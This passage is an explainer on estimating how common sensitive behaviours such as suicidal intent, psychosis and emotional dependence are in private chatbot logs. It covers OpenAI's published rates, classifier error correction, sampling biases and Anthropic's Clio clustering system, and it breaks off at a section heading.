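# Privacy-preserving methods for estimating sensitive behaviours in private chat logs

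## What is being counted, and who is allowed to see it

Privacy-preserving measurement of chat logs estimates how common a behaviour is among a chatbot's users without having people read their conversations. The behaviours are mostly ones a user would not want a stranger to know about, such as suicidal thoughts, signs of psychosis, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and attempts to misuse it. Normally only the company that runs the chatbot (the provider) holds the conversations, but researchers, auditors and regulators (outside parties) often want the rates to judge whether a product is safe or whether a change to it helped. The methods draw on survey statistics, cryptography, secure hardware and, more recently, language models that read the chats in place of people.

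The best-known rates are for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Around 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Each figure is a prevalence, the share of users, conversations or messages in a stated period that show a given behaviour. OpenAI called the analysis initial and warned that, because these behaviours are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers a lot.

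Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, a newsletter column from the same week, applied the rates to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, which gave 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million in each of the other two groups. OpenAI notes that some users fall into more than one group, so the three figures can't be added to get a total. The share of users in at least one group is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

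Platformer hoped for updated data within six months to a year, but OpenAI does not seem to have published any. Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), from May, contains a new prevalence figure. OpenAI released numbers on teenagers in October 2026, but those in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover only time spent, with an average of under 15 minutes a day and fewer than 2% of teens chatting for more than three hours straight. The audience has since passed one billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), and the default model has changed. Multiplying the old 0.15% by a billion gives 1.5 million people, but nobody outside the company can say whether the rate has held.

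### Users, conversations, messages and weeks

OpenAI gave two rates for each behaviour, one per user and one per message. For suicide the pair is 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages. A user enters the first count with a single qualifying conversation, whatever else they typed that week. The second count sets the qualifying messages against all the messages that everyone sent. If both rates use the same definition and cover the same week, a simple relation connects them:

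message rate ÷ user rate = flagged messages per flagged user ÷ total messages per average user

For psychosis and mania, OpenAI uses the same wording for both rates and reports them as 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. A flagged user therefore produced about one flagged message for every seven messages that an average user sends in total. Because OpenAI rounded to a hundredth of a percentage point, the true ratio could be anywhere from about one in fifteen to one in four. It is also unclear from the post whether "messages" includes ChatGPT's replies. Including them could roughly halve the message rate if only users' messages can be flagged.

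The suicide pair does not allow even that much, because its two rates use different definitions. The user rate (0.15%) covers explicit indicators of potential planning or intent. The message rate (0.05%) is broader, covering explicit *or implicit* indicators of *ideation* or intent. Messages from someone who hints all week at not wanting to be alive but never mentions a plan therefore count toward the message rate, while that person is left out of the user rate.

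Conversations are a third unit, and people surveyed are a fourth. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites figures of both kinds in its review of earlier work. Anthropic classed 2.9% of all conversations with its chatbot Claude as "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship. In a survey, 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health, and an estimated 8% of UK adults use AI for emotional purposes weekly. These figures can all be true because they count different things. A programmer who had one conversation about a divorce and 199 about code would count as a user in a survey that asks about any such use, but only one of their 200 conversations would count towards a conversation rate.

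The length of the period also affects counts of people who did something at least once. With a fixed population of users, OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% would give a yearly figure of 0.15% if the same people were in crisis every week, but 7.8%, or 52 times as high, if they were different people each week. These cases call for quite different responses, but a weekly rate alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

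Shortening the period studied can only lower a count of people who have *ever* raised a subject, but it may barely change the average share of conversations about that subject. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) linked participants' ChatGPT histories to their scores on the PHQ-8, a standard depression questionnaire. The researchers calculated the share of each person's conversations that concerned mental health, then averaged these shares over people so that heavy users did not dominate. The average was 5.7% for the 195 participants who scored 10 or more, and 3.1% for the 571 who scored lower. Restricting the histories to the two weeks before the questionnaire barely changed the figures (6.7% and 3.2%).

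Even with the unit fixed, the definition can change the answer more than anything else. A study by McBain and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, summarised in epocrates' *Defining mental health use of AI* (2026), scored 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations with a single classifier, a program that assigns labels to conversations. When the definition required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem, 0.21% of conversations qualified. When any mental health content was enough, 4.90% did, a 23-fold difference from the same conversations and scoring. The classifier's errors make both figures uncertain, but they don't undermine the researchers' main point that a "mental health" rate means little until its publisher states what counts.

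Some cases do not fit neatly into one unit. Human raters at Anthropic found it hard to agree exactly on a conversation's topic because users combine several. A thread about a bad week at work may include career coaching, advice about a colleague and signs of burnout. The company therefore allowed more than one topic label per conversation, so the topic shares can add up to more than 100%. Other cases span several conversations. OpenAI described warning signs that emerge only across separate chats, each of which looks harmless alone. Even a very good program will miss those users if it judges one conversation at a time.

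### The parties and what each one sees

Every arrangement involves five roles. The *user* writes the conversation, and the *provider* stores it. The *provider's analyst* is the employee who produces the rate, and may or may not have permission to open individual chats. The *outside party* wants to measure or check that rate. The *attacker* is anyone, including an analyst or a researcher, who tries to learn something about a particular person from any material they can get, such as a published table, a stolen file or a colleague's login.

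The table shows what the analyst and the outside party see under the main arrangements. An attacker who breaks into the analyst's account sees what is in the middle column, and one who only reads publications sees what is in the right-hand column.

| Arrangement | Provider's analyst sees | Outside party sees |
|---|---|---|
| Human review: staff read a sample of chats | Whole conversations | The published rate |
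| Automatic labelling: a classifier gives each conversation a label from a fixed list | Labels and counts, and the chats too if company rules allow | The published rate |
| Clustering: a language model summarises chats and software groups similar summaries | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Whichever groups the provider releases |
| Differential privacy: software adds enough random noise to a result to mask any one person's contribution | The exact result, unless the system withholds it | The noisy result |
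| Randomized response: chance alters each answer before anyone collects it | Altered answers | An estimated overall rate |
| Secure enclave: the analysis runs in hardware-isolated memory that the operator should be unable to read | The program's output | The output, and a signed statement of which program ran |
| Secure aggregation: cryptography lets a server compute a total without the individual values | The total | The total |

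The approaches in the last three rows protect users from the provider only if the provider does not also keep a readable copy of the same chats. Most chatbot companies do keep one, at least for a while. At those companies, the practical gain is only that fewer employees see the data and an outside party can get a result without receiving it.

People already read some chats. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, when the company detects users who are planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small trained team that can ban accounts. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* portrays a tiny group that cannot keep up with millions of messages and whose work felt like reading people's diaries. This kind of review is meant to find individuals. It cannot be used to estimate a rate, because a queue of alarming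 chats lacks a defined behaviour, a known denominator and a representative sample.

A company that holds the conversations may still not know how often a behaviour occurs in them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article reprinted in Khaleej Times, describes a period when OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress.

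Outside parties have started to get partial access. In a pilot by Anthropic, external partners chose the research questions for Anthropic Insights, the company's clustering system. They first tested their set-ups on WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users agreed to share. Anthropic's legal and privacy teams then reviewed the final versions before the system ran on Claude conversations. Transluce, an independent evaluator of AI models, received anonymized information from OpenAI and Anthropic on how people talk to ChatGPT and Claude about mental health, and released a dataset describing that use in August 2026. Both arrangements let outsiders shape or reuse a measurement, but the companies still control the underlying conversations, so an outsider who doubts a figure cannot simply repeat the count.

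### Private is not the same as correct

Every published rate raises the questions of whether it reveals anything about an individual and whether it is accurate. A good answer to one doesn't imply a good answer to the other, though people often use the word "trustworthy" to cover both.

Suppose a firm of twelve people uses a chatbot, and the provider sends the manager a weekly count of employees whose chats showed suicidal intent. One week the count is one. Dana then leaves the firm, and the next week the count is zero. Both counts may be accurate, and together they give the manager a strong hint that Dana was the employee counted. If the provider had sent random numbers instead, the manager would have learned nothing about Dana, but the numbers would have been useless.

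OpenAI's 0.15% figure carries far less risk of exposing someone than the Dana case, because one person among 800 million makes no visible difference to a rate rounded to two decimal places. Nearly all the doubt about the figure concerns its accuracy, which depends on which cases the classifier missed, which harmless chats it flagged and how the behaviour was defined. The risk of exposure grows as the provider breaks the data down more finely, by country, age, employer or week, and outside parties often want those breakdowns most.

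The methods mostly address one question each. Differential privacy limits what anyone can infer about a person from a result, but if the input labels are wrong, the result will be wrong too. A signed statement from a secure enclave can show which program ran, but not that the program recognises psychosis.

### Why removing names is not enough

Deleting names and email addresses from transcripts does not make them safe to share, because people also identify themselves by describing their lives. A city, a rare disease and an employer may each fit thousands of people but together fit only one. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) gives WildChat as an example. Its publishers used software to detect and redact identifying details before release, but later researchers still found many private disclosures because the context revealed them.

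Mollaeefar and colleagues also measured disclosure directly, in 100,342 conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that users had shared by public link and search engines had indexed. Pattern-matching software first replaced phone numbers and other structured items with placeholders. A language model then checked for anything the software had missed and assessed whether scattered details could identify someone when combined. It found privacy risks in 8,131 conversations, about 8%. The pipeline's labels matched those of expert annotators 77.5% of the time, so the 8% is a rough estimate. It may also understate the rate in private chats, since these users had chosen to create a link. Conversations longer than 15,000 characters contained risks 2.5 times as often as short ones, and in longer conversations 60% of the disclosures came in the final quarter. If people in distress tend to write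 at length, the chats most important to these estimates are also the hardest to anonymize.

Users share material with chatbots even though they know it is sensitive. Tran, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), surveyed 300 US ChatGPT users, of whom 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for email or social media posts. Yet 47.0% had discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal matters. A leak can also expose disclosures that no other record holds. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told the chatbot, but not her therapist, her parents or her best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Tran and colleagues cite a 2024 leak in which the chatbot company WotNot left more than 340,000 chat logs in unprotected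 cloud storage.

The same survey asked what would make sharing acceptable. Each respondent judged 30 short scenarios that varied who received the chats, for what purpose and under which safeguards. Consent, anonymization and the removal of identifying details affected people's judgments. Changing the recipient from a hospital to a technology company had no detectable effect, nor did changing the purpose from research to advertising. The sample is small and covers ChatGPT users in general, not people in crisis. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, noted how little research had studied people who use general chatbots for their mental health. Still, two of the three safeguards that affected judgments depend on cleaning the text, and the redacted WildChat conversations show how much information about a person can remain afterwards.

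## Estimating a rare rate from classifier labels

Cleaned transcripts can still identify people, so providers mostly keep the text in-house and publish only totals of the labels a classifier assigns. The classifier is now usually a language model with written instructions. These totals are hard to get right because, when a behaviour is rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce as many mistaken flags as there are real cases.

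### How OpenAI Signals labels messages

OpenAI has not said how it produced its 0.15% figure for suicidal planning. Its best documented labelling system is the one used for Signals, a public dataset on what people use ChatGPT for, launched in February (OpenAI, 2026). Signals has no category for suicide, psychosis or emotional dependence, but a provider would need much the same steps to count those.

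According to the data dictionary OpenAI supplied with the first release, the system starts by drawing 100,000 messages from each month. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day in mid-2025 (Harvard Gazette, 2025), so the sample includes roughly one message in 800,000. Weights of at most 1.5 make each day of the month count in proportion to its real traffic.

Software then removes personal details from the text and detaches it from the user's account. The message keeps a few coarse facts, such as age group, country and subscription plan. Without the account, nobody can tell whether two messages came from one person or two, so Signals can estimate the share of messages but not the share of users. Producing a figure like "0.15% of weekly users" requires a pipeline that keeps some link between one person's messages.

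Next, a language model labels each message. The instructions come from an earlier study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), and the dictionary includes them in full. David Deming, an economist on that team, explained in the newsletter forklightning that they label single messages because many people keep one never-ending conversation that jumps between topics, so a single label for all of it would mean little. A message on its own often lacks context, so the model also receives the ten before it. Someone who described a suicide plan thirty messages ago and now writes "thanks, I feel calmer" could still look untroubled. According to a staging copy of OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* page, the system also cuts each message off at 5,000 characters.

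The model must choose exactly one of 24 topic labels, which gives a general picture of usage but works badly for measuring a sensitive behaviour. If a user asks for help with the wording of a goodbye letter, the natural label is editing. The closest label to an emotional one is "relationships and personal reflection", which Deming put at 1.9% of messages. It also covers everyday questions, such as the dictionary's example of what to do for a tenth anniversary.

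In the last step, software merges the 24 labels into seven broad topics, tallies them, adds random noise for differential privacy and rounds each share to three decimal places. OpenAI put the share of messages with signs of psychosis or mania at 0.01%, which would round to 0.000. Even without rounding, the estimate would be imprecise, because a month's sample would contain about ten such messages on average and could easily contain four or seventeen by chance.

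OpenAI has continued the series in *Signals individual data* (2026), which it updated in October. The data run to September 2026 and cover Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, but not enterprise accounts or the coding agent Codex.

### An earlier study that kept the link to users

OpenAI had labelled private chats for emotional content before Signals. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) focused on Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's feature for spoken conversation. They compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had ranked among the top 1,000 by voice messages on at least one day. The joint announcement by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, reports nearly 40 million interactions. The paper reports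 about 36 million classifications of just over 3 million conversations, so the announcement's figure seems to count classifier runs, around twelve per conversation.

Five broad classifiers checked each conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. Twenty narrower ones checked for specific signs, such as affectionate language towards the chatbot or distress when it was unavailable. A narrow classifier ran only if a related broad one had flagged the conversation. This saved a lot of computing, but it meant that the narrow classifiers couldn't detect anything in conversations the broad ones had missed. The system stored the labels with internal user identifiers and kept no text.

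That link made the main finding possible. Among roughly 6,000 power users who chatted mostly in English, most set off a typical classifier in fewer than 1% of their conversations, or never. A small number of users in the top tenth set it off in more than half of theirs. An average over all conversations would have hidden these people. But the rates do not apply to ChatGPT as a whole. In a separate run on 398,707 conversations, most of the classifiers fired three to ten times as often on voice chats as on text chats.

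### Who is missing from the sample

OpenAI's report on Signals says the dataset excludes users with a declared age under 18 and users who opted out of letting the company train on their chats. The staging copy of the methodology page also lists deleted conversations and deactivated or banned accounts, which neither the report nor the dictionary mentions. Every provider that builds such a sample has to decide how to handle these. The exclusions are probably harmless for a question like "how many people use ChatGPT for cooking?", but each of them could matter for sensitive behaviours.

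People who opt out of training may well have more to hide than people who don't. If 20% of users opt out and they are twice as likely to be in crisis, data that excludes them will give a rate of 0.15% when the true rate is 0.18%. Opting out also doesn't always exclude a user's conversations. Christakis (2026), in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You*, found at least two providers where one click on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down silently overrides the user's opt-out for that whole conversation.

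Excluding minors limits the estimate to users who declare themselves adults, including any fifteen-year-old who claims to be eighteen. It gives no basis for guessing the rate among teenagers, who are the subject of much of the public worry. This gap is large for a product with such a young audience. In the study that Harvard Gazette described, adults aged 18 to 25 alone sent nearly half of the messages.

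Deletion almost certainly biases the estimated rate downwards. Suppose users delete a third of the conversations in which they discuss suicide and 5% of all others. A true rate of 0.15% of conversations then falls to 0.105% among those that remain, and more careful labelling cannot correct this. A provider could avoid the bias by labelling chats as they happen and keeping only the label after the user deletes the text. Many users would reasonably object that deleting a chat should also delete its label.

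Excluding banned accounts matters most for estimates of misuse. If a company bans 80% of the people who try to misuse its chatbot and then samples from the remaining accounts, it will find about a fifth of the misuse. Better enforcement would then look like fewer attempts. OpenAI has not said whether any of these exclusions apply to its October 2025 figures.

### False flags and missed cases

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. If 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) are true cases, a classifier with 80% sensitivity flags 1,200 of them and misses 300. The number of false flags among the other 998,500 users depends on its specificity.

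| | 99.9% specificity | 99% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| True cases flagged | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Non-cases flagged | 999 | 9,985 |
| Apparent rate | 0.22% | 1.12% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 55% | 11% |

The second classifier overstates the rate more than sevenfold, even though both sound excellent. The 300 missed cases matter much less, since catching them all would add only 0.03 percentage points to either apparent rate.

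OpenAI acknowledged the problem in a footnote to its October 2025 post. It compared the task to testing for a rare disease and said it has to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. But it did not publish its sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it had corrected its rates for either.

If 0.15% is the share of users that the system flagged, then at most 0.15% of users were falsely flagged, so the specificity per user must be at least about 99.85%. The true rate could still be near zero if almost every flag was false, or 0.30% if every flag was right and the classifier caught only half of the cases.

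Counting users requires a classifier with a much lower false-positive rate than counting conversations does. If a classifier judges one conversation at a time and wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, a user with 50 harmless conversations in a week has a 0.5% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. Specificity falls from 99.99% per conversation to 99.5% per user, and the false flags alone would come to more than three times OpenAI's 0.15%. Phang and colleagues noticed the same effect within single conversations. Their standard method counted a conversation as positive if any message triggered the classifier, which they warned could bias long conversations towards false positives. For the private chats, they used a variant that judged each whole conversation at once.

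### Correcting the apparent rate

A provider that knows its classifier's sensitivity and specificity can undo the distortion. The apparent rate is the sum of the true cases that the classifier catches and the non-cases that it flags by mistake. With p for the true prevalence:

apparent rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

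p = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the better classifier in the table, this is (0.0022 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0012 / 0.799, or about 0.15%, which matches the true rate.

The numerator is a small difference between two small numbers, an apparent rate of 0.22% and a false-flag rate of 0.10%, so a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. With the true specificity of 99.9%, the formula gives 0.15%. If the provider assumes 99.95%, it gives 0.21%, and if the provider assumes 99.8%, it gives 0.025%. At 99.7%, the estimated rate of suicidal users is negative. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter far less, since assuming 90% when the truth is 80% only lowers the estimate from 0.15% to 0.13%.

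So how many chats would people have to label to pin specificity down? To know a value of 99.9% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the provider needs about

1.96² × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 96,000

labelled non-cases, or roughly 100,000. Even after all that reading, the corrected prevalence could lie anywhere between 0.125% and 0.175%. A small test can come out perfect and still be close to useless here. If people check 1,000 non-cases and the classifier flagged none of them, its false-flag rate could still be 0.3%, twice the prevalence that the provider is trying to measure.

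Running the classifier on more chats does not reduce the error from false flags and missed cases. In the example, they push the apparent rate up by 0.07 percentage points, whether the sample has a million users or a billion. Chance variation in a sample of a million users moves the rate by only about 0.01 points either way.

### Making fewer human labels go further

*Stratified sampling* has people read the chats of a larger share of the users who are likely to be cases. In the running example, the provider splits its million users into the 2,199 the classifier flagged and the 997,801 it did not. People then read the chats of 1,000 flagged users and 10,000 unflagged ones. They would confirm about 546 cases among the flagged users and about three among the unflagged, which scale up to 1,200 and 300 cases in the full groups.

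With only three cases found, the real number of missed users could be anything from about 60 to 875, but the overall estimate would still be between roughly 0.13% and 0.21%. If people instead checked 11,000 users picked completely at random, they would find only about 16 cases, and the range would be 0.08% to 0.24%. Adding a middle group of users about whom the classifier was unsure usually improves the estimate further. It helps little with a large group that has very few cases, because finding none in several thousand chats does not rule out a few hundred among nearly a million people.

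*Prediction-powered inference* takes another route, combining a huge number of machine labels with a small random sample that people have also labelled:

estimate = average machine label over all chats + average of (human label − machine label) over the chats people read

The first term is easy to compute and precise, but biased. The second measures that bias, and adding it removes the bias without requiring the sensitivity or specificity. In the example, the machine average is 0.22%, the average difference is about −0.07%, and the sum is 0.15%.

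For rare behaviours, adding classifier labels to human labels improves the estimate only slightly. With 10,000 human labels and a classifier with 99.9% specificity, the uncertainty falls from ±0.076 to ±0.071 percentage points. The gain is small because the precision depends on how often the classifier and the human readers disagree, and this classifier makes about 1,300 mistakes per million users when there are only 1,500 cases to find. With 99% specificity, the uncertainty grows to ±0.20 points, so the provider would do better to use the human labels alone. A refined version, which gives the classifier labels less weight when they are poor, reaches ±0.057 points with the better classifier. That improvement is worth having, but the provider still needs thousands of human readings.

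Both methods need people to read a random sample of the private chats that the estimate describes. Reading flagged chats at least has a safety rationale, but most chats in a random sample would be ordinary ones by people who had done nothing to attract attention. The rules behind Signals forbid such reading, and its researchers did not view the raw text of any message.

The obstacle is the company's own rule for these studies. Christakis found that every provider in the comparison reserves the right to have people read conversations, though only Google's Gemini warns users about this in the interface. A provider could in principle let a few clinicians label a random sample under strict controls. It could also ask users for permission, but those who agree to share a conversation about suicide may differ greatly from those who refuse. Using a stronger language model to label the sample would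 protect privacy better, but the correction would then measure disagreement with that model, and any mistake it shares with the classifier would stay in the estimate.

### Checking labels when nobody may read the chats

Without human labels on the real traffic, researchers have to test their classifiers on other data. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against a small set of internal example conversations. They also compared the labels with survey responses from 4,076 voice users, though only about 400 of them also chatted mostly in English, which the classifiers required. Among these, people who agreed that they considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad classifiers more often. This is decent evidence that the labels track something real, but it can't validate a prevalence estimate, because a classifier that flagged three times too many conversations in every group would show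 the same pattern.

Public chats are the usual substitute for private ones, especially those in WildChat, which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected by offering free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent. Researchers can read these chats and compare a model's labels with human ones. Chatterji and colleagues used this method to test the instructions that Signals now uses. *How People Use ChatGPT*, Thoughtful Technologist's commentary on their methods, reports that the test set had 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

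A set of 149 conversations is small but usable for broad topics. For a behaviour that occurs in 0.15% of conversations, a random set of that size would contain 0.2 cases on average, so it can't measure sensitivity. It also couldn't show that specificity is high enough, since a perfect score on 149 non-cases is still compatible with a false-flag rate of 2%. A *Washington Post* analysis, quoted in aritang's *ChatGPT usage*, had the same limitation despite a larger sample. People classified 500 of 47,000 shared ChatGPT conversations by topic, with a margin of error of 4.36 percentage points. That margin is small enough to tell whether a topic takes up a tenth or a third of all chats, but far too large to estimate a rate below 1%.

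A classifier can also agree well with human readers yet miss many of the cases it is meant to find. *WildFeedback* (2024), which was built on WildChat, had a GPT model and human annotators mark signs that users were dissatisfied with the chatbot's answers. On a scale where 0 means chance and 100 means perfect agreement, the model and the humans scored 50.4, close to the 54.1 that the humans scored with each other. The model's overall accuracy was 81.8%, but it caught only 48.4% of the dissatisfied cases. Someone who saw only the agreement scores might think the model was nearly as good as a person and publish a count that missed about half of those cases.

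Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's responses in serious mental health situations for OpenAI, and their agreement on whether a response was desirable ranged from 71% to 77%. This doesn't show how well they would agree on whether a user showed signs of psychosis or suicidal intent, which is the judgment behind OpenAI's prevalence rates. OpenAI published no comparable figure for that judgment. If experts disagree about that too, even a large manual review would have trouble measuring a classifier's accuracy. Readers who mistake one non-case in 500 for a real case produce more false positives than a classifier with 99.9% specificity, so they can't reliably tell whether the classifier has reached that level.

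A classifier that does well on public chats may do worse on private ones. Most WildChat conversations consist of a single exchange, according to *WildFeedback*, whereas signs of a crisis may build up over a long conversation. In a pilot run by Anthropic (2026), three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat before Claude answered them for about 250,000 private conversations. Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic. Anthropic attributes this to WildChat's skew towards casual and creative use, and says that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. Its own staff get around this by rewording their questions over several weeks, but the outside groups could not because each new round of results would have needed another privacy review.

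Anthropic gave no error rates, and its warning is about categories in general, not rare behaviours. But even a modest failure of this kind would ruin an estimate of a rare rate. WildChat contains a lot of fiction, and a classifier could easily flag stories about suicide by mistake. Suppose that a classifier wrongly flags 0.2% of non-cases on WildChat but only 0.1% on the provider's own traffic. If the provider took its specificity from WildChat and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, it would estimate a true rate of 0.15% as 0.025%, a sixth of the true rate.

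## Grouping conversations by clustering their summaries

Clustering needs no list of labels, whereas a classifier can only count behaviours that somebody has defined. Software groups similar conversations, and a language model then describes each group. If people started asking a chatbot to impersonate a dead relative, a clustering system could show those chats as a new group, while a classifier for suicide, psychosis and dependence would probably miss them.

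The best-documented system of this kind is Clio. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) explains how Anthropic built the system to study what people do with Claude. Anthropic now calls the system Anthropic Insights, and it still works in much the same way.

### One conversation, step by step

Suppose Marta, a night nurse in Leeds, writes to Claude at three in the morning. Her husband Tom died in March, and she has talked to Claude most nights since. She asks whether it is normal to prefer this to seeing her sister. Forty messages later, she asks for help with an email to her manager about swapping shifts.

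Clio starts by answering a set of questions about the conversation, which Anthropic calls facets. Ordinary code can handle simple ones, such as the number of messages, and a language model reads the transcript to answer the rest. One standard facet asks for the user's overall request. Its instructions forbid names, places and other proper nouns, and limit the answer to two sentences. For Marta, the answer might be "The user asked for support after a bereavement and whether relying on a chatbot for company is healthy." This leaves out Tom, Leeds and the email.

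Another program turns this sentence into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates. The program has learned to give sentences with similar meanings nearby coordinates, even if they share few words. Marta's sentence would be close to "The user wanted comfort after losing a spouse" and far from "The user needed help with a database query." Because only the summary gets an embedding, anything the summary leaves out has no effect on the grouping.

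The grouping itself uses *k-means*, a standard algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, and the algorithm places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. This makes the following total small, though not always as small as possible:

total = sum over all conversations of (distance from the conversation's point to its group's centre)²

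Every conversation goes into exactly one group, even if it fits badly. Anthropic keeps its values of k, the number of groups, secret because they could help someone work out how large a coordinated campaign could grow before it formed its own group. Suppose Marta's conversation joins 120 others about grief.

Clio then drops any group with too few conversations or too few different accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside analysis of Clio, gives 50 conversations as an example minimum. Without the account minimum, one person with 200 chats about the same divorce could make up a group on their own.

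For each group that remains, a more capable model reads 50 randomly chosen summaries from the group and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the group apart from its neighbours. Marta's group might be named "Seek comfort and company after the death of a partner".

A model with different instructions then audits the text for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means that the text could identify one person or a handful, 2 that it could identify a particular organisation or community, and 3 that it could narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people. Text with no identifying details scores 5. Text passes with a score of 3 or higher, so a cluster name that mentioned nurses at a particular Leeds hospital would fail. Text does not fail for being about a sensitive subject. One worked example in the auditor's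 instructions describes a user's severe suicidal thoughts and scores 5.

Finally, Clio arranges the groups in a hierarchy, because a large run can produce thousands of them. A model proposes broader categories for groups with similar names, removes duplicates, assigns each group to the category that fits best and renames the categories to match their contents. Marta's group might sit under "Cope with grief and loneliness", which sits under "Get emotional support and personal advice". The analyst sees the groups' names, descriptions and sizes, and can break the groups down by other facets such as language. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, including $45 for the first step, in which the model reads every transcript.

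### What the 2024 tests measured

Anthropic tested the steps separately and together. Authorised staff read 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations with several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. Staff also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 groups. On average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

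Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole system on 19,476 artificial chats that Claude wrote in 15 languages on 20 known topics, such as financial planning. Clio summarised and grouped the chats without access to the topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set of 19,488 chats about 18 harmful topics, it got 84% right. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlapping topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which probably affected both the analysis and the quality of the test chats.

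These are good results for broad topics, but they are weak evidence about rare behaviours. The topics in the first set had almost 1,000 chats each on average, whereas a behaviour with a prevalence of 0.15% would have had 29. Clio also received the correct list of topics for the final step. When it also generated the broad categories, most were sensible, but it placed many chats about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

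To test privacy, the auditor scored 5,000 real conversations at three stages. About 10% of the raw conversations and 1.5% of the summaries scored 1 or 2, while none of the final group descriptions scored 3 or below. The auditor had been right on 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details. But Clio uses the same auditor to remove risky descriptions and to count those that remain, so any kind of private detail the auditor misses would be missed at both steps. These results are not a mathematical guarantee of privacy. *Urania* (2025) set out to provide one, and *CLIOPATRA* examines how an attacker could extract private information from the descriptions.

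### Finding what nobody was looking for

Clustering is most useful for finding patterns that appear only across many conversations. For example, Clio found a large group in which many different accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged them one at a time had nothing to flag. Investigators concluded that the accounts were automated and coordinated, and Anthropic removed them. Another group contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same elaborate prompt. Clio also helped expose people who were reselling access to Claude.

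Much of the privacy protection is turned off for these safety investigations. Clio applies no minimum group size and no audit, and the few staff with access can trace results back to individual accounts and read flagged conversations, so the privacy scores above don't apply here.

Clio can also help find a classifier's mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, a model rated how concerning each one was from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average rating in each group with the share that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they diverged revealed classifier errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of conversations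 in a group devoted to unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes.

A provider could use the same comparison on a classifier for suicidal intent to find which kinds of harmless chat it flags, without anyone reading the chats. The comparison would still miss any error that the classifier and the rating model both make, although the concern ratings tracked human ratings well in a test on 200 conversations.

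Clustering also misses some new behaviours. *CALLIOPE* (2026), which presents a rival method without embeddings, identifies topics that emerged after a model's training as a weak point of systems with fixed embeddings. Tamkin and colleagues had already warned that the summarising model can misread slang and miss recent news. If teenagers coined a new word for self-harm that sounded like a video game, their chats could easily be grouped with chats about gaming.

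### Why group sizes make poor rates

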